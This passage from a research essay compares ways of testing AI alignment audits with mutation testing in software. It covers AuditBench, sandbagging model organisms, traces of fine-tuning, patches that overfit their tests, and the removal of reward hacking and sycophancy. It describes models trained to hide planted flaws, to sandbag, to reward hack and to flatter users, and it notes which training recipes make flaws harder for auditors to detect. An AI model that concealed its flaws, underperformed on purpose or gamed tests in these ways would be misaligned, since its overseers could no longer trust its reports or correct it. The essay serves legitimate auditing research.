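The agent also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only works for the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

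A low score therefore doesn't show that a tool is useless. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the experiment, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. Anyone comparing tools with AuditBench should rerun all of them whenever they change the agent, because a better agent could change the ranking.

### AuditBench by the standards of software testing

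The scoring has a serious weakness because it does not penalise wrong guesses, and the instructions encourage the agent to submit close to ten. An agent that submitted ten guesses, each with an independent 10% chance of being right, would succeed 65% of the time. AuditBench's main comparison also includes no clean models, so it cannot measure the false alarm rate. Taylor and colleagues' blue team would have done much better under these rules.

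Some of the behaviours are also easy to guess, because flattery, deference to users, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment are familiar worries about chatbots. If the judge always accepted those four guesses, an agent that never queried the model would succeed on 4 of the 14 behaviours, or 29%, not far below the 35.5% for ordinary chat. The true figure is probably lower, because the judge is instructed to reject vague guesses. Running such an agent would be an easy way to measure it.

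The answer key lists one behaviour per model, but each model also keeps Llama's original behaviours. An agent that correctly reports one of these gets no credit. Training can also add flaws by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for unplanned behaviours in 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in about a fifth, the model finished its reply and then made up the user's response. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. On average, 11.2% of the pairs in the KTO data had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been.

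They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst case, the share of replies with an imaginary user fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Like LAVA's accidental memory errors, the imaginary users came from building the testbed.

The researchers used twelve of the 56 models to develop the tools, including to choose settings such as the strength of steering. These twelve cover six behaviours, planted in both ways, and appear to count in the final scores. The results for deference and for concern about animals cover 64 audits each, 16 on each of four models, and both behaviours are in the development set. The model on which sparse autoencoders revealed the opposition to regulation is also in that set.

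This probably gave the tools some advantage over ordinary chat, but it doesn't explain the best result. Scaffolded text completion scored 82.6% on document-trained models with KTO, and none of these were in the development set. All 12 development models had ordinary fine-tuning against confession. Separate scores for the other 44 models would remove most of the doubt, though some of them share behaviours with the 12.

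The 896 audits in each configuration are also weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only 14 behaviours, all in copies of the same base model. The difference between always failing and always succeeding on one behaviour is seven percentage points in a tool's score, which is more than the gap between the first and third tools. The gap between scaffolded text completion and chat is better supported, at least for Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues also released Qwen versions, but their main results don't use them.

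A language model judges which audits succeeded. Different versions of Claude generated the training data, conducted the audits and marked the answers, so these models may share ways of describing a behaviour that a person would find too vague or wrong. Mistakes spread evenly across the tools would leave their ranking mostly intact, but the ranking could be wrong if some tools encourage broader guesses and the judge is lenient about those. People could check this by marking a random sample of audits from each configuration.

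### Flaws that models conceal

An ordinary software bug doesn't behave differently because someone is looking for it, and a program can't give false answers about its bugs. Some bugs are hard to trigger, such as those LAVA inserts, and a few disappear when a programmer attaches a debugger, because this changes the program's timing.

Language models can deny having a planted behaviour, and AuditBench's models were trained to do so with KTO. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the testbed, this training cut the confession rate on test prompts from about 51% to about 2% in document-trained models, and from about 9% to about 1% in conversation-trained ones. A model that confesses half the time would confess to nearly every auditor who tried five such prompts, while one that confesses 2% of the time would confess to about one auditor in ten.

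Without this step, one simple trick would have found most of the flaws in the document-trained models, a weakness they would have shared with LAVA-M. The training also makes the models more like the case that most worries alignment researchers, a capable model that hides its flaws from its testers. Such a model presumably wouldn't answer honestly when asked about its secret goals.

AuditBench's models learned not to talk about their planted behaviour, but they still display it in front of the auditor, so ordinary chat reliably exposes flattery. A person hiding a habit of flattery would stop flattering the investigator. Cedar and Oak come closer to this kind of concealment, because underperforming on a test is itself a way of hiding something, and Cedar's mistakes look like those of an honest weaker model.

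Even so, the red team decided when and how those two models would hide their abilities, and trained them to do it. A model that came to conceal something on its own might first have to work out that it was being tested and choose which answers to get wrong. Taylor and colleagues point out that an auditor might catch this reasoning if the model writes it down, and that direct training removes this opportunity. They chose direct training because future models may not need to reason in writing, though they say this assumption is probably too cautious for today's systems.

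Their models may also not understand that they are underperforming on purpose. If so, tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal values have less to detect. The practice round provides weak evidence for this. One model, trained on the answers of a model told to do badly, sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team's methods worked better on it.

These differences suggest that real concealment could be easier to detect than the trained kind, while others suggest it could be harder. Training on one correct example restored Cedar's performance, but a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might resist such training, or perform well whenever it recognised training and underperform again afterwards. AuditBench's models learned to hide their behaviours mainly when replying as an assistant, and user sampling and text completion get around this by not asking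 for the assistant's reply. Nobody knows whether concealment that a model developed itself would also be weaker outside the assistant's replies.

One way to measure the effect of trained concealment is to audit each model before and after it learns not to confess, but AuditBench's main results include only the later versions. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. Auditors did far worse in the sandbagging game, but the flaws, auditors and methods all differed, so concealment may account for only part of the gap.

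Taylor and colleagues suggest using training documents to build models without a ready-made rule for sandbagging, to see whether they can do it undetected. This would be closer to concealment that a model arrives at by itself. It would also be harder to score, because there might be no password to restore the model's full performance, and a low test result could then mean either that the model was hiding its ability or that it lacked the ability.

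## How the training recipe changes which technique looks best

The AuditBench agent succeeded more than twice as often on models trained with the easiest recipe to audit as on models taught the same behaviours with the hardest. This may be partly because the training itself leaves traces in a model. A technique that picks up these traces can identify a planted behaviour without detecting anything that an unplanted one would share, much as a fuzzer with a dictionary finds LAVA's bugs by looking up their trigger values.

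### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found marks of this kind in 33 model organisms made by narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data about a single subject or task. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice about health, money or extreme sports, six played a guessing game around a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

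As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The method compares these numbers before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, and average the results over all the passages.
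3. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the model's activations while it writes and see what comes out.

Fine-tuning a model on false facts about baking changed its activations even on random web text, where they should barely have changed if the fine-tuning had affected only how the model handles cakes. When researchers converted the difference between its activations and the original model's into words, those words included "Culinary". When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added its activation difference as it wrote, it offered a cosy cat coffee. Depending on the model and the type of behaviour, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

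Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The traces, and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| The traces only | 82% | 24% |
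| 50 prompts to the models, but no traces | 39% | 1% |

The agent could usually name the subject without asking the model a single question. Details were much harder, even with the traces.

The likely cause is that all the examples in a narrow training set share a subject, so a model can lower its training error by leaning towards that subject all the time, even where it's irrelevant. To test this, the researchers took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tried. In two of them, predictions on ordinary text improved, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. The third had changed so much overall that the test couldn't isolate the trace.

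Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the training set weakened the traces substantially, and at a one-to-one ratio no agent's average score exceeded 2. However, one of the three models also learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A technique that relies on these traces could therefore do very well on narrowly trained models but find nothing in a model whose flaw came from ordinary development.

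### Seven recipes for the same behaviour

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three behaviours using different training recipes to see how much the recipe matters. The behaviours were a belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a military subject came up. The study used two small models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, with about a billion parameters each.

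Six of the recipes add the behaviour to a finished model using example conversations, documents, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Each of these three methods is used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh recipe reruns the whole DPO stage of OLMo's original training, with less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs altered or added. The model then learns the behaviour along with everything else in that stage, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. This took about four hours on four high-end graphics processors, compared with half an hour on one for the other recipes.

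A behaviour that shows up more often is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all the models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. In OLMo, the rates were 23% to 31% for the cake facts, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. They left out the document-trained submarine models because the OLMo versions revealed the behaviour in their ordinary answers. AuditBench does not control for how often models show a behaviour.

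They tried four techniques on these models, each time comparing the model with one that didn't have the behaviour:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering adds the average difference in activations while the model writes, as in the earlier study.
- The logit lens converts activations from any layer directly into predictions of the next word, as if the model had finished processing.
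- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for the way activations change from layer to layer.

The logit lens gives the clearest picture of how unpredictable the results were. This table shows how much of its predicted probability, at OLMo's last layer, went to words related to the planted behaviour:

| Recipe | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the original training | 0% | 0.01% | 3.4% |
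| DPO, with unrelated data | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| DPO | 0% | 0.01% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, with unrelated data | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Conversations | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, with unrelated data | 2.1% | 0.01% | left out |
| Documents | 2.4% | 0.02% | left out |

A researcher who had planted only the cake facts would conclude that the logit lens works best on models trained on documents. One who had planted only the Italian food preference would conclude that it works best on models trained with DPO mixed with unrelated data, and one who had planted only submarines would say the same of models trained on conversations. The submarine models all mention submarines about equally often, yet the highest score is 20 times the lowest. Many of the smallest scores in the table are probably noise. Steering also worked best at different layers, the middle layer for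 Italian food and later layers for submarines.

Models that learned the behaviour as part of the original training were the hardest or second hardest to read with oracles and steering, for every behaviour and both base models. The oracles were right about 10.8% of the time on these models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all seven recipes.

Passing a behaviour on to another model was an even easier way to make it hard to read. The researchers had each model answer a set of prompts, then trained a clean copy of the other base model on the answers until it showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher. Oracle accuracy on these students averaged 16.3%, and only 5.6% when the teacher had learned by DPO. The researchers suggest that written training data has an unnatural style that marks the teacher, while the student is trained only on the teacher's ordinary writing.

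Adding unrelated data did not reliably help. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it made the oracles clearly less accurate in two, clearly more accurate in two, and about as accurate as before in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that even a little unrelated data helped. They kept the amount of behaviour training fixed, so some of their improvement may have come from a weaker behaviour, whereas Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour's strength constant. The second experiment was also flawed, because about 36% of one source of unrelated data was duplicates.

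To check whether the differences between recipes were due to chance, the researchers repeated the cake recipes with the training data in two other orders. The scores changed much less than they did between recipes, but the cake models were generally hard to read, so their scores had little room to move. Changing the data itself or the base model mattered more. Newly generated data for the submarine behaviour made the models less readable even though they mentioned submarines at the same rate, and switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which recipe's models were easiest to read.

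All of these results depend on having a model without the behaviour to compare against. Without that comparison, the techniques generally did worse, and for Italian food the oracles' large differences between recipes nearly vanished. An auditor of a real model may have no such reference, or only one that differs in many other ways. The experiment also used tiny models and harmless behaviours, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect for a large model with a dangerous flaw. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any ranking of techniques based on a single recipe.

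### What else the training breaks

Fine-tuning can also damage parts of a model unrelated to the planted behaviour. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking every model organism against the original model on three criteria.

The first requirement is that the model shows the behaviour on prompts with the trigger and not on matching prompts without it. The second is that the model has kept its abilities, measured by general knowledge (MMLU), the quality of its chat answers (MT-Bench) and, where relevant, expertise in a particular field. The third is naturalness, meaning that another language model shouldn't be able to tell the model's written reasoning from the original's, and its activations shouldn't reveal the subject of its training. All 11 earlier projects reviewed had measured how often the behaviour appears, but only four had fully reported a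 test of general knowledge, and none had fully reported a test of chat quality.

They then re-examined two published collections of models. Models in the first, Pando, follow a hidden rule when they make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Pando's creators had trained them to answer in a single word. In a sample of 80, chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and naturalness of reasoning was only 46.7%. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason. Asking for an explanation is an obvious technique for an auditor to try, and testing it on such a model makes it look less useful than it is.

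Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained all 80 models with DPO on the same rules, which repaired much of the damage to the models' knowledge and chat quality. They ran nine techniques on both versions of each model. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most.

The second collection came from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Across 19 of its OLMo models, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Its performance also correlated with chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). So while damage to a model can leave an obvious mark that makes a flaw easier to find, it can also make the flaw harder to find, perhaps because a damaged model no longer represents the relevant ideas as clearly.

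The correlation of 0.76 may be misleading because the 19 models have only three behaviours between them. The submarine models were by far the easiest to read. If they were also the least damaged, the correlation would be high even if damage made no difference among models with the same behaviour.

A third set of models suggests that damage doesn't always shift a score in the same direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases in medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for the young, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They measured how many of the words from the Jacobian lens were relevant to the bias. Among models with the racial bias, relevant words were more common in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, relevant words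 were less common in those with better chat quality (−0.40). An experimenter therefore can't correct a score for damage by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Merging back towards the original

The proposed remedy is to train the behaviour in with DPO and then undo part of the change. If *W*₀ stands for the original model's adjustable values and *W*₁ for the values after training, the merged model has

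*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

At *q* = 1 the model is the trained one, and at *q* = 0 it is the original. In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared about as often at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, but too rarely at 0.6 or below. As *q* fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% of the original's to 97%, and the reasoning became indistinguishable from the original's. Some of that recovery is unusable because it happens at values of *q* where the bias has already faded.

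Merged models had the best combined scores for all three biases. The researchers also advise against mixing in general chat data unless there's another reason to do so. In all six comparisons, adding chat data made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. With one chat collection, for example, 11.1% of the answers contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original.

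This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour, but the medical models' activations had almost no traces even without mixing, so there was little for it to remove. Mixing can remove one signature and add another, so anyone who builds a testbed should check for both.

All these criteria favor model organisms that resemble the model they were made from. Such a model organism is a good stand-in for a genuinely misaligned model only if the misaligned model would also resemble an aligned one.

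### Is real misalignment a small departure from a sound model?

Software testers assume that a competent programmer's program is close to a correct one, and a flawed model may likewise be close to a sound one. Research cited by Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters very little and mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. Changing a behaviour can also take very little data. Szablewski and colleagues needed just 80 documents to give Gemma its preference for Italian food. If a real flaw comes from a few badly chosen rewards late in training, the model may be close to a sound version of itself, and a small planted flaw may be about the same size as the real one.

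The best reply is that a small change to a model's parameters can greatly change its behaviour. The six models trained on harmful advice saw examples from a single field but became misaligned on other subjects too. Closeness is useful in software because a tester can list the nearby programs and rule them out one at a time. A tester can't do this for a language model, because nearby models differ across billions of parameters.

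A flaw might also come from the bulk of a model's training. Suppose a model learned to flatter people from millions of ratings in which users preferred flattering answers. Without those ratings, it would also have learned different things about tone, length and caution, so the sound version might be far from the flawed one.

The experiments described here can't settle this. They measured how far planted flaws move a model, and the movement was small largely because the flaws were planted by briefly training a finished model. Measuring the same distance for a real flaw would require the corrected version of a misaligned model, which is seldom available.

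### From small behaviours to large ones

Planted-flaw tests would also need a counterpart to the coupling effect, which in software means that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. For trained models, the counterpart would be that techniques which find small planted behaviours also find large, diffuse ones.

"Diffuse" can describe either the behaviour, which may affect a few topics or nearly everything, or the training data that produced it. Existing results cover four combinations, though with different techniques and measures:

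| | Training data on one subject | Training data on many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Limited behaviour | False facts and secret words: an agent with the traces usually identified the subject | Behaviours learned during a stage of broad training: oracles were right 10.8% of the time |
| Wide-ranging behaviour | Harmful advice that led to general misalignment: an agent recognised the problem from the traces alone in 3 of 6 models | Ordinary chat training: little or no trace |

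The argument for a coupling effect is that a large flaw gives an auditor more to find. An auditor will see a model misbehave on most subjects by asking about any of them, but may never ask about submarines if the model misbehaves only on that subject. The lower left cell is mildly encouraging, since the technique worked on half of the models with a wide-ranging flaw.

The results in the right-hand column are evidence against the analogy with software. Techniques did worse as the training data became broader, even for the same behaviour at the same rate. In software, a test catches both simple and complex faults because the program gives a wrong answer. But a technique that detects traces of narrow training doesn't rely on the behaviour itself, so a more serious behaviour won't necessarily leave more evidence for it to detect.

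The lower right cell is probably closest to the flaws that worry alignment researchers, though chat training is not a flaw. Chat training shows that broad training can change a model a lot without leaving this kind of trace, but a broad flaw might still be easy to find in some other way.

Researchers could easily copy Offutt's original experiment by planting one behaviour in each of two models and both in a third, then checking whether the techniques that find each behaviour alone also find the pair. Judging by Xue's logs with two defects, the success rate would probably be well below Offutt's 99% for mutants. Even a good result would apply only to combinations of planted behaviours.

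### One technique on planted and unplanted behaviours

The more direct approach is to try the same technique on both kinds of flaw. Kane and colleagues did this with limited-parameter fine-tuning, which rests on the idea that a model learns a behaviour faster if it already has that behaviour in hidden form.

The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them for 100 steps or so, while allowing only a random fraction of its trainable values to change. Another language model grades how strongly the behaviour then appears. The result is

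*R* = score with limited training ÷ score when all the trainable values can change

An *R* of 0.64 means that limited training brought out 64% as much of the behaviour as full training did. The auditor compares this with *R* for models that don't have the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model. No model learns anything if too few values can change, but if all of them can, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25% of the values.

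The researchers first tested it on their own five models with hidden bad habits, which prompting had failed to distinguish from the controls. With 5% of the values free to change, all five learned their own habit faster than the controls did. When the researchers trained every model on every habit, four of the five learned their own habit at nearly the full rate and the other habits much less well. The exception was the model that leaves long tasks unfinished.

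They then compared the seven AuditBench models that had passed their screening with the original Qwen3-14B. This time the examples were related to the planted behaviour but did not show the behaviour itself. For the model that argues against AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing a company's internal safety checks and urging it to release its AI quickly. All seven models learned faster than Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the values could change.

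Qwen3-14B isn't an ideal control here, because it hadn't been through any of the extra training. Perhaps a model that has recently been fine-tuned on odd behaviour learns more easily in the next round. The five earlier pairs are more convincing on this point, since their controls had also been fine-tuned.

Unplanted behaviours avoid this problem, because no experimenter has trained them in. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express what looks like emotional distress after several turns of conversation. With 15% to 25% of the values free to change, it showed nearly as much distress as after full training, while models from the Qwen and OLMo families did not. In a second comparison, Gemma learned to express distress with only 5% of the values free to change, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with references to birds. The amount needed for distress differed between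 the two comparisons, so an auditor can't apply one cut-off everywhere.

The other case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and its false claims to have run code. With 5% of the values free, *R* was 0.64 for these claims. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had not found in the model.

Those last two are weak controls. Developers train models hard against recommending drugs, so Qwen may have learned slowly because of that training. Claiming to have run code also differs little from writing the code and describing what it should print. The test may therefore have measured how easy each behaviour was to learn, and no one ran the same test on another model to rule this out. The Gemma result is better supported because it held in comparisons with other models as well as other behaviours.

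Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate of 59% to 100%, even if we treat the AuditBench models as a random sample, which they weren't. For the two unplanted behaviours, the range is 16% to 100%. The unplanted cases also included six comparisons with a model or behaviour that should have shown nothing. None produced a false alarm, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 46%. Kane and colleagues don't claim to have established either error rate, and they didn't compare their technique with others in a realistic audit.

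The auditors also knew what to look for. Other researchers had already documented both unplanted behaviours, and the technique can test only for behaviours the auditor has examples of. The two cases show that the technique can work on a flaw nobody planted, so its success can't come entirely from traces of deliberate planting. Measuring how often it works would require a blind test on several dozen models, some with documented flaws and some without, including some that had harmless fine-tuning.

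## Scoring techniques that remove flaws

An auditor leaves the model unchanged, so an experimenter only has to compare the auditor's report with the planted flaw. A technique that removes flaws changes the model, so the experimenter has to check that the flaw is gone everywhere, including on prompts outside the test, and that whatever worked before still works.

A repair of the `min` function can fail both requirements and still pass its tests. Suppose a programmer has mistakenly written a version that always returns `a`, and the test suite expects 1 from both `min(1, 2)` and `min(2, 1)`. The second test fails. This change makes it pass:

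```java
public int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a == 2)
        return 1;
    return a;
}
```

The original fault is still there, because `min(5, 3)` returns 5. The change has also added a new fault, because `min(2, 7)` now returns 1, where the faulty version correctly returned 2.

### Patches that pass the tests

Early tools for automatic program repair produced patches much like this. They generated many changes to a faulty program and accepted any that passed its tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches reported for three such tools. Most of the patches failed the tests meant to validate them and had been accepted only because of errors in the original experiments. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and only deleted some of the program's functionality.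 Deleting code is an easy way to satisfy weak tests. For example, if one test checks that a program doesn't crash on a damaged image and no other test opens an image, a patch that removes the image reader will pass.

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, point out that the tests used to find a patch can't also show whether it is correct or merely overfitted to those tests. They therefore used students' programs that came with two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and one, which the repair tool had no access to, to grade it. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

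A test generator can easily supply extra tests, but it needs a source of correct answers. If it records what the faulty program returns, the tests will show when a patch changes something that used to work, but not whether the repair is complete, because the recorded answers are wrong wherever the bug has an effect. This is one reason to also have people review patches, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did.

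### Using mutants to strengthen the tests

Weak tests also inflate the scores of modern coding agents. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a description of each problem and writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, so a different, incorrect patch may also pass.

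Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to write stricter tests. The model first wrote general tests for each problem, then added tests for relevant lines that no test had run. Finally, it altered the correct patch to make mutants that were wrong but passed the existing tests, and wrote tests to kill them.

Equivalent mutants, which testers normally throw away, were useful here for finding tests that are too strict. They are correct solutions written in a different way, so a test should not reject them. Three language models voted on which mutants were equivalent.

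The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The score of the top agent at the end of 2025 fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In one problem, the program had to give a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text.

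| Tests added to the originals | Average drop in agents' scores |
|---|---|
| General tests | 10.3 points |
| General tests and tests for lines not yet run | 11.3 points |
| All of these and tests based on mutants | 14.6 points |

Mutants therefore account for only about 3.3 points of the drop. But because they came last, they could add only what the earlier tests had missed, and they might have contributed more on their own.

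Some of the new tests were instead too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems by hand and found 53 whose tests required a detail of the official fix that a correct patch didn't need. They corrected these tests before calculating the final scores. With the 53 problems left out, the average drop is 11.2 points, so the inflation is large either way, but its exact size depends partly on human judgement.

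### Training on planted bugs

Planted bugs are also useful for training, because each one comes with a known answer. In 2024, OpenAI trained a language model to criticise code, using bugs that people had inserted into ChatGPT's answers and then described. The critic caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, people usually preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers. This is weaker evidence, because a convincing comment can still miss the bug. More recent projects train models to fix bugs, and tests can check the fixes directly.

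In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) suspected that deliberately inserted bugs are poor practice for fixing real ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4 create bugs in two ways. They either told it to insert a bug, or asked it to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the result if an existing test failed.

They then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on successful repairs. All versions first learned from the same 5,600 or so examples, and most then learned from about 1,200 more of a single kind. The test was SWE-bench Verified with its original tests:

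| Source of the extra examples | Real problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Bugs inserted on instruction | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith, a collection of bugs made by rules and language models | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym, a collection made by undoing people's past changes | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs from adding features | 51.9% |

Bugs inserted on instruction gave no benefit but did no harm. Planted bugs in general may still be good training material, since the shared examples, which raised the model's score from 25% to 49.9%, came partly from SWE-smith.

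The advantage of accidental bugs is also small, about ten problems out of 500. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the same fine-tuning on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.2%.

It is also unclear whether the accidental bugs helped because they were more realistic. Their mix of types was closer to that of real bugs, but the edits that caused them changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 in SWE-bench Verified, and were about 11 times as long. The accidental bugs were also harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of them, compared with 55% of the bugs inserted on instruction, and this difficulty may be why they helped more. Most of the bugs inserted on instruction involved mishandled shared or stored data, as the instructions had suggested, so different instructions might have produced bugs that were better for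 practice.

### Removing a planted behaviour for good

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored techniques on whether they removed a flaw, whether they had side effects and whether the flaw returned. They planted a form of cheating in two models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. When a multiple-choice question included a hint, such as a senior researcher's claim that the answer was E, the models chose E even though E was wrong.

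The measure of success is the exploit rate. Of the questions a model answers correctly without a hint, it is the share on which the model switches to the wrong answer when the hint appears. The techniques included:

- **Fine-tuning** on 1,000 questions with misleading hints and correct answers.
- **Unlearning**, which trains the model to make the cheating answers less likely.
- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning that has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the better answers.
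- **PEARL**, their own version of GRPO. It also starts the model partway through an answer in which it was cheating, and rewards it for recovering.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a misleading hint | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| With the planted flaw | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| After unlearning | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
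| After fine-tuning | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| After GRPO | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| After PEARL | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Unlearning had the lowest exploit rate because the model largely stopped giving usable answers, much as the early repair tools removed bugs by deleting functionality. When there is a hint, the model almost never answers correctly, and random guessing would do better. GRPO failed on this small model but worked on GPT-OSS-20B, where it cut the exploit rate from 70.3% to 6.6%. PEARL cut it to 2.0%.

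He and colleagues trained the repaired models further to see whether the flaw would return. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised the exploit rate from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model repaired by fine-tuning, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the model repaired with PEARL. A test run right after the repair would have missed this partial return.

They also trained the repaired models on 2,000 examples of cheating. This brought GPT-OSS-20B back up to 35.5% when it had been repaired with ordinary fine-tuning and 21.8% when it had been repaired with PEARL. Examples of cheating can teach any model to cheat, so these results don't show that the flaw had remained in the model after the repair. The original model had gone from 26% to 70% when it was first trained on 2,000 examples, most of them cheating. If the training was otherwise similar, the repaired models were harder to corrupt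 than the original. On Qwen3-4B, the fine-tuning repair withstood the 2,000 examples better than PEARL did, so neither technique is always more durable.

Their other planted flaw had no trigger. After training on insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. One bored user got a suggestion involving expired medicine. With no particular prompt to correct, the researchers used 500 general safety examples:

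| Technique | Misaligned answers after the repair | After 18,000 more examples of insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | under 2% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning in this table began with a short round of fine-tuning. Without that round, GRPO reached 0.25% and PEARL 0.13%, so their immediate scores barely differed. PEARL had modest side effects. The model trained with it answered 53.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without a hint, compared with 55.2% for the original model.

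GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward during training and graded the final answers. A model could therefore have learned to score well with that grader without becoming safer, just as a patch can overfit its tests. To check for this, He and colleagues also had other models grade the answers.

### A remedy that strengthens some flaws

A technique can remove one planted flaw and strengthen another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across several attempts at a question or several ways of asking it. These methods are attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers. The study used 108 model organisms with four kinds of planted flaw:

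- **Reward hacking.** The model cheats on tasks, for example by writing code that works only for the given tests.
- **Broad misalignment.** Training on a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice, makes the model harmful elsewhere too.
- **False clues.** The model judges restaurant reviews by words that happened to go with certain ratings in training.
- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

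The measure of success was the change in how often the model showed the flaw. Five of the methods train a model on its own answers. The other two, ACT and BCT, use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an addition that tends to bring out the flaw, such as a user's wrong guess. They train the model to respond to the second prompt as it does to the first, BCT by matching its answers and ACT by matching its internal activations.

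| Planted flaw | Runs of all seven methods in which it became rarer | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Broad misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| False clues | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

An evaluator who had planted only reward hacking would have recommended ACT, but one who had planted only sycophancy would have warned against it. Africa and Mani suggest that the results differ because sycophancy is the more stable flaw. The reward-hacking answers varied a great deal, while the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, which consistency training can reinforce.

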